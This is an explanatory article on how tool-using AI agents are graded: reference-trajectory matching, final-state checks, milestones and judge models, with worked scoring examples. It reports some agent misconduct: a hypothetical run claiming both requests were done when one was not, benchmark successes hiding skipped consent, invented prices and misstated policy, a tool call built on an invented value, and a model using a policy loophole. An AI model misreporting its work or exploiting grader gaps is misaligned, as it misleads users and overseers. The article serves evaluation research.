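# Grading AI agents when many action paths are valid: reference matching, final-state checks and reference-free judges

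## Why one task can have several correct action sequences

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can act on other software as well as write text. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions with names and arguments, such as a database lookup or a refund. When the model writes a call to a tool, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes another call or a message to the user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a typical setup. It simulates a small shop and a small airline using databases, tools for reading and changing them, a written policy, and a second language model that plays the customer. The shop's agent has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not.

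A run, or trajectory, is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results during one attempt at a task. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) also includes screenshots and the agent's stated reasoning. The record can differ from the run's actual effect on the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports having booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

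A grader turns the record of a run into a grade, usually pass or fail. Benchmarks average these grades into a score that ranks models. Developers also rerun old tasks after every change to an agent (regression tests). Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on these tests, so one wrongly failed run can send an engineer looking for a bug that does not exist. Grades also feed training. In rejection fine-tuning, developers train a model on the runs that passed, so the model also learns from any failed run that was wrongly passed. In reinforcement learning, developers use the grade as the reward.

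### One request, five runs

Suppose a customer asks a shop to change the delivery address on order W1 and to cancel order W2. The shop's policy requires the agent to check the customer's identity before doing anything else. Five runs of the task might go like this:

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | verify_identity, get_order(W1), update_address(W1), get_order(W2), cancel_order(W2) | New address on W1; W2 cancelled |
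| B | verify_identity, list_orders, cancel_order(W2), update_address(W1) | Same as A |
| C | A's calls, with a wrong address in update_address | Wrong address on W1; W2 cancelled |
| D | A's calls without cancel_order(W2) | New address on W1; W2 still active; the agent tells the customer that both are done |
| E | A's calls without verify_identity | Same as A, for a customer whose identity the agent never checked |

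Run A is the reference trajectory, the solution that the task's author recorded in advance as correct. B is also valid because it meets every requirement by another path, assuming that list_orders shows enough about both orders for the agent to know it may still change them. C and D fail because they end with the wrong result. E leaves the database exactly as A does but still fails, because the task also required the identity check.

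### Where the variety comes from

Even A's own five calls can come in other orders. Keep the identity check first, let each lookup precede the change that depends on it, and the two pairs of calls can interleave in six ways, all of them correct. More generally, $k$ independent requests that each need one lookup and one change allow

$$\frac{(2k)!}{2^k}$$

orders, which is 90 for three requests and 2,520 for four. Nobody is going to write out 2,520 reference trajectories.

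Reads, the actions that only retrieve information, also vary between correct runs. Run B, for example, replaces two lookups with one listing. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a method for training tool-using agents, points out that independent reads can come in any order and that arguments such as a result limit can differ between equally valid runs.

Writes, the actions that change the environment, are less forgiving. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Two writes $a$ and $b$ are independent if both succeed in either order and

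$$T(T(s,a),b)=T(T(s,b),a).$$

Changing W1's address and cancelling W2 pass this test, since they affect different orders. But in the τ-bench shop, once the agent changes the items in a pending order, that order can no longer be modified or cancelled. A customer who wants a new address and a different colour on the same order gets both only if the agent changes the address first.

Different tools can also do the same job. *TIER* (2026), another training method, gives full reward to every valid sequence with the right answer, regardless of its length or which of several equivalent tools the agent chose. *CIPO* (2026) has its judge accept functionally equivalent tools and ignore trivial differences such as version suffixes. Equivalence depends on the task, though. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates benchmark tasks from tool sequences and measures how far apart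 two sequences are. It assigns a distance of 0.33 to swapping a direct-flight search for a one-stop search, and 1 to swapping a read for a write. These distances are sensible for grouping similar tasks, but the two flight searches aren't interchangeable when a customer insists on flying direct.

An agent can also make a mistake, correct it and still finish the task. If the agent in run C had noticed the wrong address and called update_address again with the right one, it would have reached the same final state as run A, one call later. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. One fault they list for that leaderboard is ending a run before the agent's later corrective action. Some mistakes can't be corrected. For example, the τ-bench shop has no tool for reinstating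 a cancelled order.

Repeated runs of the same agent give some idea of how much of this variety occurs in practice. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found 1.6 to 3.3 across six models and 19 tasks, using tools closer to office work, such as email and calendars. The second count includes only tool names, so it treats runs A and C as identical. Arguments varied more than names did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of tool sequences averaged 0.87 and the overlap of arguments averaged 0.69. Both studies cover a narrow range of tasks, use models from 2024 and 2025, and measure only how one model's runs differ from each other. A typical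 run probably differs more from a reference written by a person than from another run of the same model.

Taking many different paths is not a sign of competence either. In Mehta's data, accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model took at most two distinct paths and 41–65% where it took four or more. Hard questions explain much of that gap, since they produce both more varied paths and more errors, and the association shrinks when difficulty is held constant. Yagubyan reports a similar gap, with 90.2% correct in the more consistent half of the cases and 61.2% in the other half. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which marks a run wrong if it misses a necessary tool, because missing a tool also makes the run differ from the others. Variation in arguments had no detectable relation to correctness. This suggests that differences in date formats and search phrases are mostly harmless,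 but a single argument can still ruin the result, as in run C.

### When the path is part of the task

Anthropic concludes that checking for a fixed order of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better, though run E shows why this is not always so.

A step is required if leaving it out, or doing it at the wrong point, makes the run fail the task. Otherwise it is incidental. In the example, cancel_order(W2) is required because nothing else produces the result, and verify_identity is required because skipping it breaks a rule. The two get_order calls are incidental, as B shows. Which steps are required can change with the policy. In the τ-bench shop, agents must check an order's status before cancelling it, so some lookup is required, but not a particular one.

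Rules about the path mostly protect things that the final state does not record. An agent that reads a stranger's order breaches that person's privacy but leaves the database unchanged. Consent has to come before an irreversible step, since a customer who says yes after a cancellation has not authorised it. τ-bench's policy therefore requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can skip this step and still get full marks under their grading.

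In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 read the policy and the transcripts of three models on τ-bench. It found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, depending on the model and the domain. Besides skipped steps, these violations include misstating the policy to the customer, inventing prices and ignoring a stated preference. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain themselves and confirmed 94–95% of them for each model. Because this check covered only flagged runs, it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

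Whoever is responsible for the task, in this case the shop, decides which steps are required. Anthropic recommends that the people closest to the product and its users define success. It also sets a useful standard for the result: two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Where no written policy exists, Cao and colleagues treat the agent's instructions as the policy, and they admit that their approach can't capture a profession's unwritten norms.

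Sometimes the owner's rule conflicts with the user's interest. In a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. An airline might disagree, and a better grader would not settle whose standard applies.

### Three graders and their errors

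Reference matching scores a run by how closely its actions agree with a reference trajectory such as A. A final-state check is a program that inspects the environment after the run, so it grades only the outcome. A reference-free judge is a model that grades a run from the task and the record of the run, without a reference solution. Reference matching and reference-free judges can grade the process as well as the outcome.

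Any of these grading methods can fail a run that did the task correctly (a false rejection) or pass a run that did not (a false acceptance). Vaghasiya and colleagues compared τ²-bench's verdicts on 112 tasks with those of human experts and found eight false rejections and three false acceptances. In one false rejection, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the run because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. In one false acceptance, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without starting either return. The grader passed the run because the database was unchanged, which matched the expected result.

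To summarise many verdicts, let $TP$ be the number of true successes that a grader passes, $FP$ its false acceptances and $FN$ its false rejections. Then

$$\text{verdict precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{verdict recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Verdict precision is the share of the grader's passes that are true successes, and verdict recall is the share of true successes that it passes. (The word "verdict" is there because reference matching has a precision and a recall of its own, which count tool calls.)

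Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs of web agents, had experts label them, and compared the labels with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. The checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected more than four in ten of the runs that the experts accepted. For rejection fine-tuning, Lù and colleagues care most about precision, because high precision keeps failed runs out of the training data. Recall also matters for a benchmark that ranks agents, especially if its false rejections fall mainly on agents that work in unusual ways.

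Raw agreement between a grader and an expert is easy to report and easy to misread, because two parties who both pass most runs will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=p_g\,p_t+(1-p_g)(1-p_t).$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of runs on which the grader and the expert agree, $p_g$ is the share the grader passes, $p_t$ is the share the expert passes, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two passed runs independently at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

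A hypothetical grader passes runs A and E and fails the other three. The true successes are A and B, so its verdict precision and recall are both one half. Its verdicts are correct on A, C and D, or 60% of the runs. Chance agreement is $0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.6=0.52$, so kappa is $0.08/0.48$, about 0.17. A grader that passes everything always has a kappa of 0, even on an easy benchmark where nine in ten runs succeed and so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

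Vaghasiya and colleagues built a grader that relies mainly on checks of the environment's state and tested it on 420 runs. Experts passed 365 of them. The grader passed 346, all of which the experts had also passed. Its verdict precision was 100%, its verdict recall 94.8% and its raw agreement 95.5%. Chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.83. That is still a strong result, though the same team designed the grader and chose the tasks.

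In all these measures, the expert's verdict counts as the truth, but experts sometimes disagree. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's runs, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Kappa would be 0.79 if each had passed half of those runs and 0.71 if each had passed a quarter. A grader that matches one expert nine times in ten may therefore agree with that expert about as well as another expert would.

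## Matching a run against a reference sequence

Reference matching needs at least one solution to compare runs with. Software can record the calls a person makes while doing the task, or the task's author can write the expected calls by hand. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tells users of its grading package to write them by hand. A strong model can also do the task, and then someone checks that its run is correct.

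A reference reflects the habits of whoever produced it. An author who looks up orders one at a time will write a reference that does the same, and an agent with that habit will score better than one that lists a customer's orders. A reference taken from a model's run may similarly favour other models from the same family.

Early benchmarks for web agents relied on human demonstrations. Mind2Web (2023) compared each of the agent's actions with what a person had done at that point. It used saved copies of web pages, so the agent could not try another route. According to Anthropic, later benchmarks such as WebArena check the page state and, for tasks that change data, the site's records.

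### Putting the calls into a comparable form

The grader first extracts the tool calls from the run and the reference and removes differences that don't matter. "7 October 2026" and "2026-10-07" are the same date, and a list of recipients is usually the same list in any order. Different tools can also do the same job. For example, grep and rg both search files for text, and *AgentLens* (2026), a method for grading coding agents, can treat a grep search and an rg search as the same action if both look for the same thing.

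How often such equivalents exist depends on the tools. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests whether agents achieve certain effects using tools from live servers, and 15.5% of its 4,651 checks on tool effects accept two or more interchangeable tools. If these were spread evenly and independently, about 57% of tasks with five checks on tool effects would offer a choice of tool at least once. False rejections could be rarer than that, because agents may still mostly pick the tool in the reference.

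A grader also needs a rule for failed calls. Suppose the agent calls cancel_order(W2), gets an error from the shop's server, tries again and succeeds. A grader that counts every attempt will find one more call than the reference contains. The graders in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, part of a software library for testing AI applications, leave out failed attempts by default, so the retry doesn't count against the agent. This also prevents the worse mistake of crediting an agent for a cancellation that never went through.

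Agents can also issue several calls in one turn. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, can separately score how an agent groups its calls into turns. It distinguishes an agent that makes independent calls one at a time, which is slower but can still work well, from one that issues dependent calls before their inputs exist.

### Measuring the match

The simplest comparisons return a pass or a fail. Google Cloud, in *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, defines three:

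- **Exact match:** the run makes the reference's calls in the same order and makes no others.
- **In-order match:** the run makes all the reference's calls in the same order, possibly with other calls in between.
- **Any-order match:** the run makes all the reference's calls in any order, possibly along with others.

Other measures give partial credit. Pair each call in the run with at most one matching call in the reference, and make as many pairs as possible. If there are $m$ pairs, $n$ calls in the run and $r$ calls in the reference, then

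$$\text{call precision}=\frac{m}{n},\qquad \text{call recall}=\frac{m}{r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2m}{n+r}.$$

Call precision falls when the agent makes calls that are not in the reference, and call recall falls when the agent leaves out calls that are in it. $F_1$, the harmonic mean of the two, falls in both cases.

The one-to-one pairing matters when a run repeats a call. Google Cloud describes precision as the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference. Taken literally, this definition gives full precision to an agent that issues the same refund twice, because both calls appear in the reference. One-to-one pairing leaves the second refund unmatched, which lowers precision.

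Pairing can also miss valid matches when the rule for comparing arguments is loose. Suppose a call matches if it contains all the reference call's arguments, with extra ones allowed. The reference has search(Rome) followed by search(Rome, limit 10), and the run makes the same two calls in the opposite order. A program that accepts the first match it finds will pair the run's search(Rome, limit 10) with the reference's search(Rome). The run's remaining search(Rome) can't match the remaining reference call, which needs a limit. *AuditKIT* avoids this by using maximum bipartite matching, which finds the largest possible set of pairs, so both calls are matched.

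Precision and recall ignore order. To take it into account, a grader can find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of calls that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let $L(i,j)$ be its length for the first $i$ calls of the reference and the first $j$ calls of the run, with $L=0$ if either number is zero. Then

$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if call } i \text{ matches call } j,\\ \max\{L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

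A program fills in a table of these values, which takes very little time for runs of ordinary length. The *Tool Call Order Evaluator* from UiPath, which sells software for automating office processes, divides the final length by the length of the reference. If the reference is search, filter, sort, display and the agent skips the sorting, the score is 3/4. Pydantic instead puts the length in place of $m$ in the formulas above, so extra calls also lower the score. Both checks compare only tool names.

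Finally, the grader combines the results. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, scores each exchange with the user 1 or 0 and averages the scores over the conversation, according to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*. The developer sets the minimum average needed to pass. If the customer in the example had made the two requests in separate messages, run D would match the reference on the first but not the second, and average 0.5. If the minimum were 0.5, run D would pass without ever cancelling the order.

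### How the five runs score

With A as the reference and an exact comparison of names and arguments, the five runs score as follows:

| Run | Correct? | Call precision | Call recall | Longest common subsequence, as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| B | Yes | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| C | No | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| D | No | 4/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| E | No | 4/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

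B shares three calls with the reference, A: the identity check and the two writes. B's list_orders call does not appear in A, and A's two lookups do not appear in B. B cancels W2 before changing W1's address, while A makes these writes in the opposite order, so a common subsequence can include the identity check and only one of the two writes.

B, a correct run, scores below every faulty run on all three measures, partly because each faulty run differs from A by a single call, while B takes a different route. Changing the pass mark won't help, because any mark low enough to pass B also passes C, D and E. Many real failures are further from the reference than these, but a grader most needs to catch the kind of run that does almost everything right and then cancels nothing.

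These scores also don't distinguish serious differences from harmless ones. If run A called list_orders instead of get_order(W2), it would still be correct, but it would score 4/5 on all three measures, the same as run C, which sends a parcel to the wrong address.

A grader that compares only names gives C full marks, because C's one fault is in an argument. Partial credit for arguments helps only a little. UiPath has another grader that pairs calls by name, compares their arguments strictly or by similarity, and averages the results over the expected calls. If C's update_address call gets half marks for its correct order number, C scores 4.5 out of 5, so the wrong address lowers its score by a tenth.

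### LangChain's four modes

LangChain's *AgentEvals*, an open-source package of graders, has four modes for comparing a run with a reference. Strict mode requires the same messages in the same order with the same tool calls, though the wording of the messages may differ. Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order. Superset mode requires all the reference's calls and allows extra ones, while subset mode allows only calls from the reference but doesn't require all of them.

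By default, two calls match only if the tool and all the arguments are the same. The developer can set the package to ignore arguments, to accept a call with only some of the reference call's arguments, or to accept one with additional arguments. Each tool can have its own rule, either a list of fields that must match or a function that decides whether the arguments match. LangChain's example is a function that ignores capitalization, so that "san francisco" matches "San Francisco".

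By these definitions, and assuming that the messages otherwise follow the same pattern, the modes pass the following runs:

| Mode | Arguments must match | Arguments ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A | A, C |
| Unordered | A | A, C |
| Superset | A | A, C |
| Subset | A, D, E | A, C, D, E |

B fails under every setting. It lacks the two get_order calls, so it fails strict, unordered and superset modes. It also fails subset mode because it calls list_orders, which A doesn't. D and E pass subset mode because neither makes a call that A doesn't. LangChain recommends this mode to ensure that an agent stays within its expected scope, which D and E do, as would an agent that did nothing.

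Strict mode can reject a run whose tool calls are identical to the reference's. If the agent asks the customer one more question than the reference does, the sequence of messages differs, so the run fails under LangChain's definition.

Developers who switch between products may find that similar option names mean different things. Google Cloud's any-order match allows extra calls, so it is equivalent to LangChain's superset mode and looser than LangChain's unordered mode. Pydantic's any-order setting returns an $F_1$ score instead of a pass or fail. The "subset" option for arguments lets the agent leave out some of the reference's arguments in LangChain's package, but lets it add some in Pydantic's.

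### Why loosening the match trades one error for another

If a looser setting passes every run that a stricter one passes, plus others, it can remove false rejections and add false acceptances, but not the reverse. Whether the change is worth making depends on the additional runs it lets through.

Strict mode accepts only one of the six correct orders of A's five calls counted in Section 1. Unordered mode accepts all six, but it also accepts the other 114 orders, including 96 in which the agent checks the customer's identity after doing something else.

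Allowing extra calls has a similar effect. In superset mode, an agent still passes if it makes an extra lookup, which is usually harmless, but it also passes if it cancels a third order, W3, that the customer never mentioned. A matcher that ignores arguments accepts different search phrases and date formats, but it also accepts run C's wrong address.

Some of these trade-offs do little harm, since very few tasks depend on how a city's name is capitalized. Section 1 suggested that most variation in arguments is harmless, so the shop could sensibly compare arguments loosely for reads and exactly for writes. LangChain allows this through separate rules for each tool. C then still fails, as it should, but B also fails.

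Even the strictest setting wrongly accepts some runs. An agent could make exactly A's calls and then tell the customer that it couldn't cancel W2. This run passes because strict mode ignores the wording of messages. According to *AuditKIT*'s documentation, a record of calls also doesn't show whether the agent used their results.

A model can also do the comparison. LangChain offers a prompt that gives a judge model both the run and the reference, and in its example the judge accepts "SF" where the reference has "San Francisco". Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* gives its judge model tools for exact, in-order and any-order matching. In UiPath's *LLM Judge Trajectory Evaluators*, the reference is a description in ordinary language, which can include conditions, such as requesting a login only if the user hasn't authenticated. These judges can recognise valid alternatives that a program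 would miss, but they cost more and may give different verdicts on the same run.

Another option is to add references instead of loosening the comparison. If the shop's developer records B as a second reference, an exact match against either reference passes A and B and still rejects C, D and E. But it is difficult to record every correct path. Section 1 counted 2,520 correct orders for a task with four requests, without including paths that use different tools. *AgentLens* covers more of the correct paths by merging several successful runs into a graph of acceptable paths.

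With partial credit, adding references can inflate the score of a failed run. *AuditKIT* lets a developer list several routes and scores the run against the best-fitting one, and its paper calls the resulting score optimistic because the choice of route depends on the run. Suppose an agent calls verify_identity, list_orders and update_address(W1), then stops without cancelling anything. Its call recall is 2/5 against A and 3/4 against B, so adding B as a reference nearly doubles its score even though the run failed.

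### How false rejections can reverse a ranking

If a benchmark rejected the same share of every agent's successes, its scores would be too low but the order of the agents would survive. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks, and a share $u$ of those successes takes a route that the grader rejects. With no false acceptances, its score is

$$p(1-u).$$

Agent X succeeds on 60% of tasks, and 40% of its successes are unconventional, so it scores $0.6\times0.6=36\%$. Agent Y succeeds on 50%, and only 10% of its successes are unconventional, so it scores $0.5\times0.9=45\%$. X therefore scores nine points lower than Y, even though its success rate is ten points higher.

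X would still score below Y with less extreme figures, as long as more than a quarter of X's successes were unconventional and everything else stayed the same. If 40% of each agent's successes were unconventional, X would score 36% and Y 30%, which is the right order with a smaller gap.

False acceptances don't cancel this out. If the grader also passes 10% of each agent's failures, X gains four points and Y gains five, because Y fails more often.

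It's unclear how much $u$ differs between real agents. Better agents aren't necessarily more unconventional, since Mehta found the most varied paths on the questions where models did worst. Agents could also differ in $u$ because the reference's author happens to work the way Y does.

*GISAgentBench* (2026) provides some evidence that matching runs against a reference can rank models much as checking their outputs does. It tests agents on tasks with geographic information systems, which are software for analysing maps and spatial data. It compares each output with an exact correct answer and also measures how many of the reference's required operations each agent carried out. Across models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99, and the same three models scored highest on both.

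However, agents carried out 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. We would expect such a gap when a single mistake is enough to fail a task. For example, if an agent has an independent 83% chance of getting each of six operations right, it gets all six right only 33% of the time.

On this benchmark, closeness to the reference ranked models well but was a very misleading estimate of how often they succeed. The correlation is across models rather than individual runs, so it doesn't show that closeness can distinguish good runs from bad ones. The measure also counts completed operations, which is more forgiving than matching a sequence, so a stricter comparison might rank the models differently. The benchmark uses closeness only as a diagnostic because a task can have many valid solutions.

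### When a reference sequence is the right standard

Matching by program is cheap and always gives the same grade to the same record. Pydantic says its own graders are cheap enough to run on every case in every experiment. Matching also needs only the record of the run, so a developer can use it on old logs or on calls to an outside service whose database the developer can't inspect.

Reference matching is particularly useful for locating regressions. When D fails, comparing the tool calls shows that cancel_order(W2) is missing. Checking the database shows only that W2 is still active, so an engineer has to read the record to find out whether the agent forgot the call, used the wrong order number or received an error. ADK lists regression testing among the main uses of its matching grader. For this purpose, the reference doesn't have to be the only correct path, as long as someone reviews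 each mismatch before calling it a bug.

Strictly comparing new runs against one recorded run will produce some false alarms even when nothing has changed, because the same agent often takes different paths on repeated runs. This matters much less when the workflow leaves the agent little choice.

*M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, gives another reason to match calls by program. A model judge may reward a long explanation when the tool use was wrong, or use its own knowledge to supply a tool result that the agent never obtained. A list of matched calls leaves less room for these errors, and anyone can check it line by line.

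The case for reference matching is strongest when the task requires a specific procedure. A database transaction, for example, has to begin before the updates and commit after them. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up a company policy before authorising an action. In the shop, the identity check is a required step. E skips it, and reference matching catches the omission in strict, unordered and superset mode. A grader that checks only the final database can't detect the missing step.

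UiPath goes further and recommends detailed reference annotations with deterministic graders for most uses. It reserves model judges for cases where the standard graders are too hard to configure or give the wrong weight to particular mistakes. Anthropic generally prefers to grade what the agent produced, as section 1 described, and researchers who build other graders tend to agree. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, object that a single reference path penalises legitimate exploration, and that grading isolated steps turns ordinary retries into noise.

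The two companies are probably writing about different kinds of tasks. UiPath's examples include logging in before opening a protected resource and validating data before updating a record. Businesses often prescribe a procedure for such tasks. Anthropic also writes about coding and research agents, which can usually reach a good result in many ways. Neither company gives error rates to support its advice, so the choice has to depend on how much freedom the agent has in the task.

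The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Anthropic still recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders pass a correct answer. Its sample evaluation for a customer-service agent includes a list of required calls: an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. The list omits the incidental calls that a full reference sequence would contain. A matcher doesn't distinguish incidental calls from required ones, so it penalizes B's missing lookups in the same way as E's missing identity check.

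## Checking required actions and conditions in place of one sequence

A developer can avoid penalising incidental differences, such as the two lookups missing from run B, by specifying only what the task requires. This may include actions, intermediate events, or rules about order.

### Comparing only the writes

Gaia2 is a Meta benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, a calendar and a cab service. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) grades agents' runs with a program called the ARE Verifier. An earlier Meta paper, *ARE* (2025), describes the same program and the platform it belongs to.

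Human annotators create a reference for each task, which is a dependency graph of the smallest set of writes that solves the task. An arrow from one action to another means that the first must come before the second. Two actions can come in either order if no chain of arrows connects them. For the shop task, the graph would contain update_address(W1) and cancel_order(W2) with no arrow between them.

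The verifier then works through these steps:

1. It ignores the run's reads. The platform's developers have marked every tool as a read or a write.
2. It counts how often the run used each write tool and compares the counts with the reference. Any difference fails the run.
3. It sorts the reference's writes so that each one comes after everything it depends on.
4. For each reference write, it looks for an unmatched write in the run with the same tool and equivalent arguments. Identifiers, such as the ID of the email being answered, must be identical. A language model compares free text, such as the body of an email, using guidelines for that tool.
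5. It checks that everything the write depends on came earlier in the run.
6. If the task sets a delay, such as ordering a cab when nobody has replied after three minutes, it checks the timing. The action may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

A run passes only if every reference write has a match. Run B passes because its two writes match and their order doesn't matter. Run C fails at step 4, and run D fails at step 2. Run E passes because verify_identity only retrieves information, so the verifier ignores it.

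Gaia2 also treats messages to the user as writes, so a check on the message's text could catch an agent that makes exactly A's calls and then tells the customer that it couldn't cancel W2. When the user just wants information, the final message is the only write in the reference, and the agent may find the answer in any way.

In longer conversations, the verifier runs each time the agent reports back to the user. The next user message arrives only if the agent has passed so far, because the annotators wrote the later messages assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. An agent that stops to ask an unplanned question will therefore probably fail, since its question ends the turn before it has made the expected writes.

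Ignoring reads also makes references reusable. Meta created 320 of the 1,120 tasks by altering existing ones, for example by making tools fail at random or putting another agent in charge of each app. The required writes stayed the same, so Meta didn't need new references.

### How accurate the verifier is

Meta first tested the verifier by changing a reference in ways known to either preserve or break the solution, then checking that the verdict was right. Such tests cover only the mistakes someone has thought of, so the team also labelled 450 real runs by hand. For comparison, the team gave a judge model the agent's actions and the same criteria in a prompt. Both graders used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

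| Grader | Agreement with labels | Verdict precision | Verdict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Judge model with the criteria in its prompt | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that roughly 140 of the 450 runs succeeded. The judge model therefore passed about 100 of the roughly 310 failures, while the ARE Verifier passed one or two. Kappa is about 0.95 for the verifier and 0.43 for the judge.

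Since both graders had the same criteria, the gap comes from how they applied them. The verifier uses ordinary code for counting, ordering and comparing identifiers, and uses the model only for narrow questions about pieces of text. The verifier's results depend somewhat on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, agreement was 0.96 and recall fell to 0.89, though the team had tuned the prompts for Llama. Froger and colleagues don't report how those two models performed when judging the whole run, so a stronger judge might have narrowed the gap.

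The more serious limitation is that Gaia2's annotators designed each task so that only one set of writes solves it, and the verifier depends on this. The recall of 0.95 therefore doesn't show how the verifier would treat valid solutions that use different writes. It would reject at least some of them. For example, a run fails if the agent sends a message with the Chats app when the reference uses the Messages app. Benchmark designers can avoid this by naming the app in the request, but a shop can't control how customers word their requests.

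The labels may rest on the same assumption. They record the "expected verifier outcome", so it is unclear how the labellers marked an unusual run that would have satisfied the user.

The verifier also rejects runs in which the agent corrects its own mistake. If the agent in run C notices the wrong address and enters the right one, it has called update_address twice, so it fails at step 2. *ARE* presents this as an advantage because it distinguishes an agent that gets a calendar entry right the first time from one that has to fix it. Rejecting the run makes sense when the mistake has consequences before the agent corrects it, as with an email to the wrong person. But most shops would probably consider it a false rejection if the address was wrong for only three seconds.

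But the same count also detects when an agent cancels a third order, W3, an error that LangChain's superset mode would accept. Dropping the count to allow corrections would also allow unwanted writes like this one.

### Milestones and forbidden events

Apple's benchmark ToolSandbox doesn't penalise extra actions unless they are on a list of forbidden events. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, grade 1,032 tasks by milestones, which are events that must happen at some point in the run. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The run has four milestones:

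- The service is on.
- The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments.
- The agent has called send_message with the right arguments, after the first two milestones.
- The message is in the phone's database, with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

The first two milestones can come in either order. The second is a read, which the ARE Verifier would ignore. Requiring a particular read is reasonable here because ToolSandbox has a main search tool for each kind of data. In the shop example, a milestone for get_order(W2) would again fail run B, which got the same information from list_orders.

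The grader keeps a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn. It gives each milestone $v_i$ a similarity between 0 and 1 to each snapshot, then looks for the best assignment $f$ of milestones to snapshots that respects the dependency graph. With $m$ milestones, the score is

$$\text{score}=\max_f\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sim}\big(v_i,\,s_{f(i)}\big),$$

unless the run contains a forbidden event, in which case it is 0. In one task, the agent has no way of finding out the current time, so any call to the tool that computes time differences must rest on an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored zero.

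If the shop task has two milestones, setting the new address on W1 and canceling W2, run D scores one half. An engineer can then see which part went wrong, but the developer still has to require a full score for a pass.

Milestone checks pass the corrected version of run C because the right address appears in a later snapshot. They also pass an agent that enters the right address and then overwrites it with a wrong one, because a single matching snapshot is enough. Cancelling W3 doesn't lower the score unless the developer has forbidden it. ToolSandbox also has a check for unwanted database changes between two milestones, which can catch some of these runs if the developer adds it.

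Checking only for forbidden events rewards an agent for doing nothing. On tasks that an agent can't complete with the tools provided, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, even though Mistral-7B scored only 29.8 overall and GPT-4o scored 73.0. Lu and colleagues explain that Mistral-7B often failed to call any tools, so it avoided the forbidden ones.

### Conditions on the record

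A developer can write the rule that run E breaks, an identity check before anything else, as a condition that a program tests against the record, call by call:

$$\text{for every call } c_j \neq \text{verify\_identity},\ \text{some earlier } c_i \text{ is a successful verify\_identity}.$$

Several research groups have built languages for such conditions, mostly based on temporal logic, a branch of logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) includes operators that cover earlier calls, which suit rules about what must already have happened. *VIGIL* (2026) includes a rule form that allows one event only after another, and variables that tie both events to the same value. The shop needs such a variable because otherwise the rule would allow an agent to verify one customer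 and then change a different customer's order.

A small change in a condition's wording can let a forbidden sequence pass. Suppose the developer requires the identity check before any write, instead of before any other call. Of the 120 possible sequences of A's five calls, 40 meet this weaker condition and only 24 meet the stricter one. In the other 16, the agent reads an order before checking who is asking, which the shop's policy forbids.

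A condition can also require any one of several actions. If the policy requires an agent to check an order's status before cancelling it, as in τ-bench, the developer can require an earlier lookup whose result includes that order. Either get_order(W2) or list_orders would then satisfy the condition.

Adding the strict identity condition to the list of required writes gives the right verdict on all five runs:

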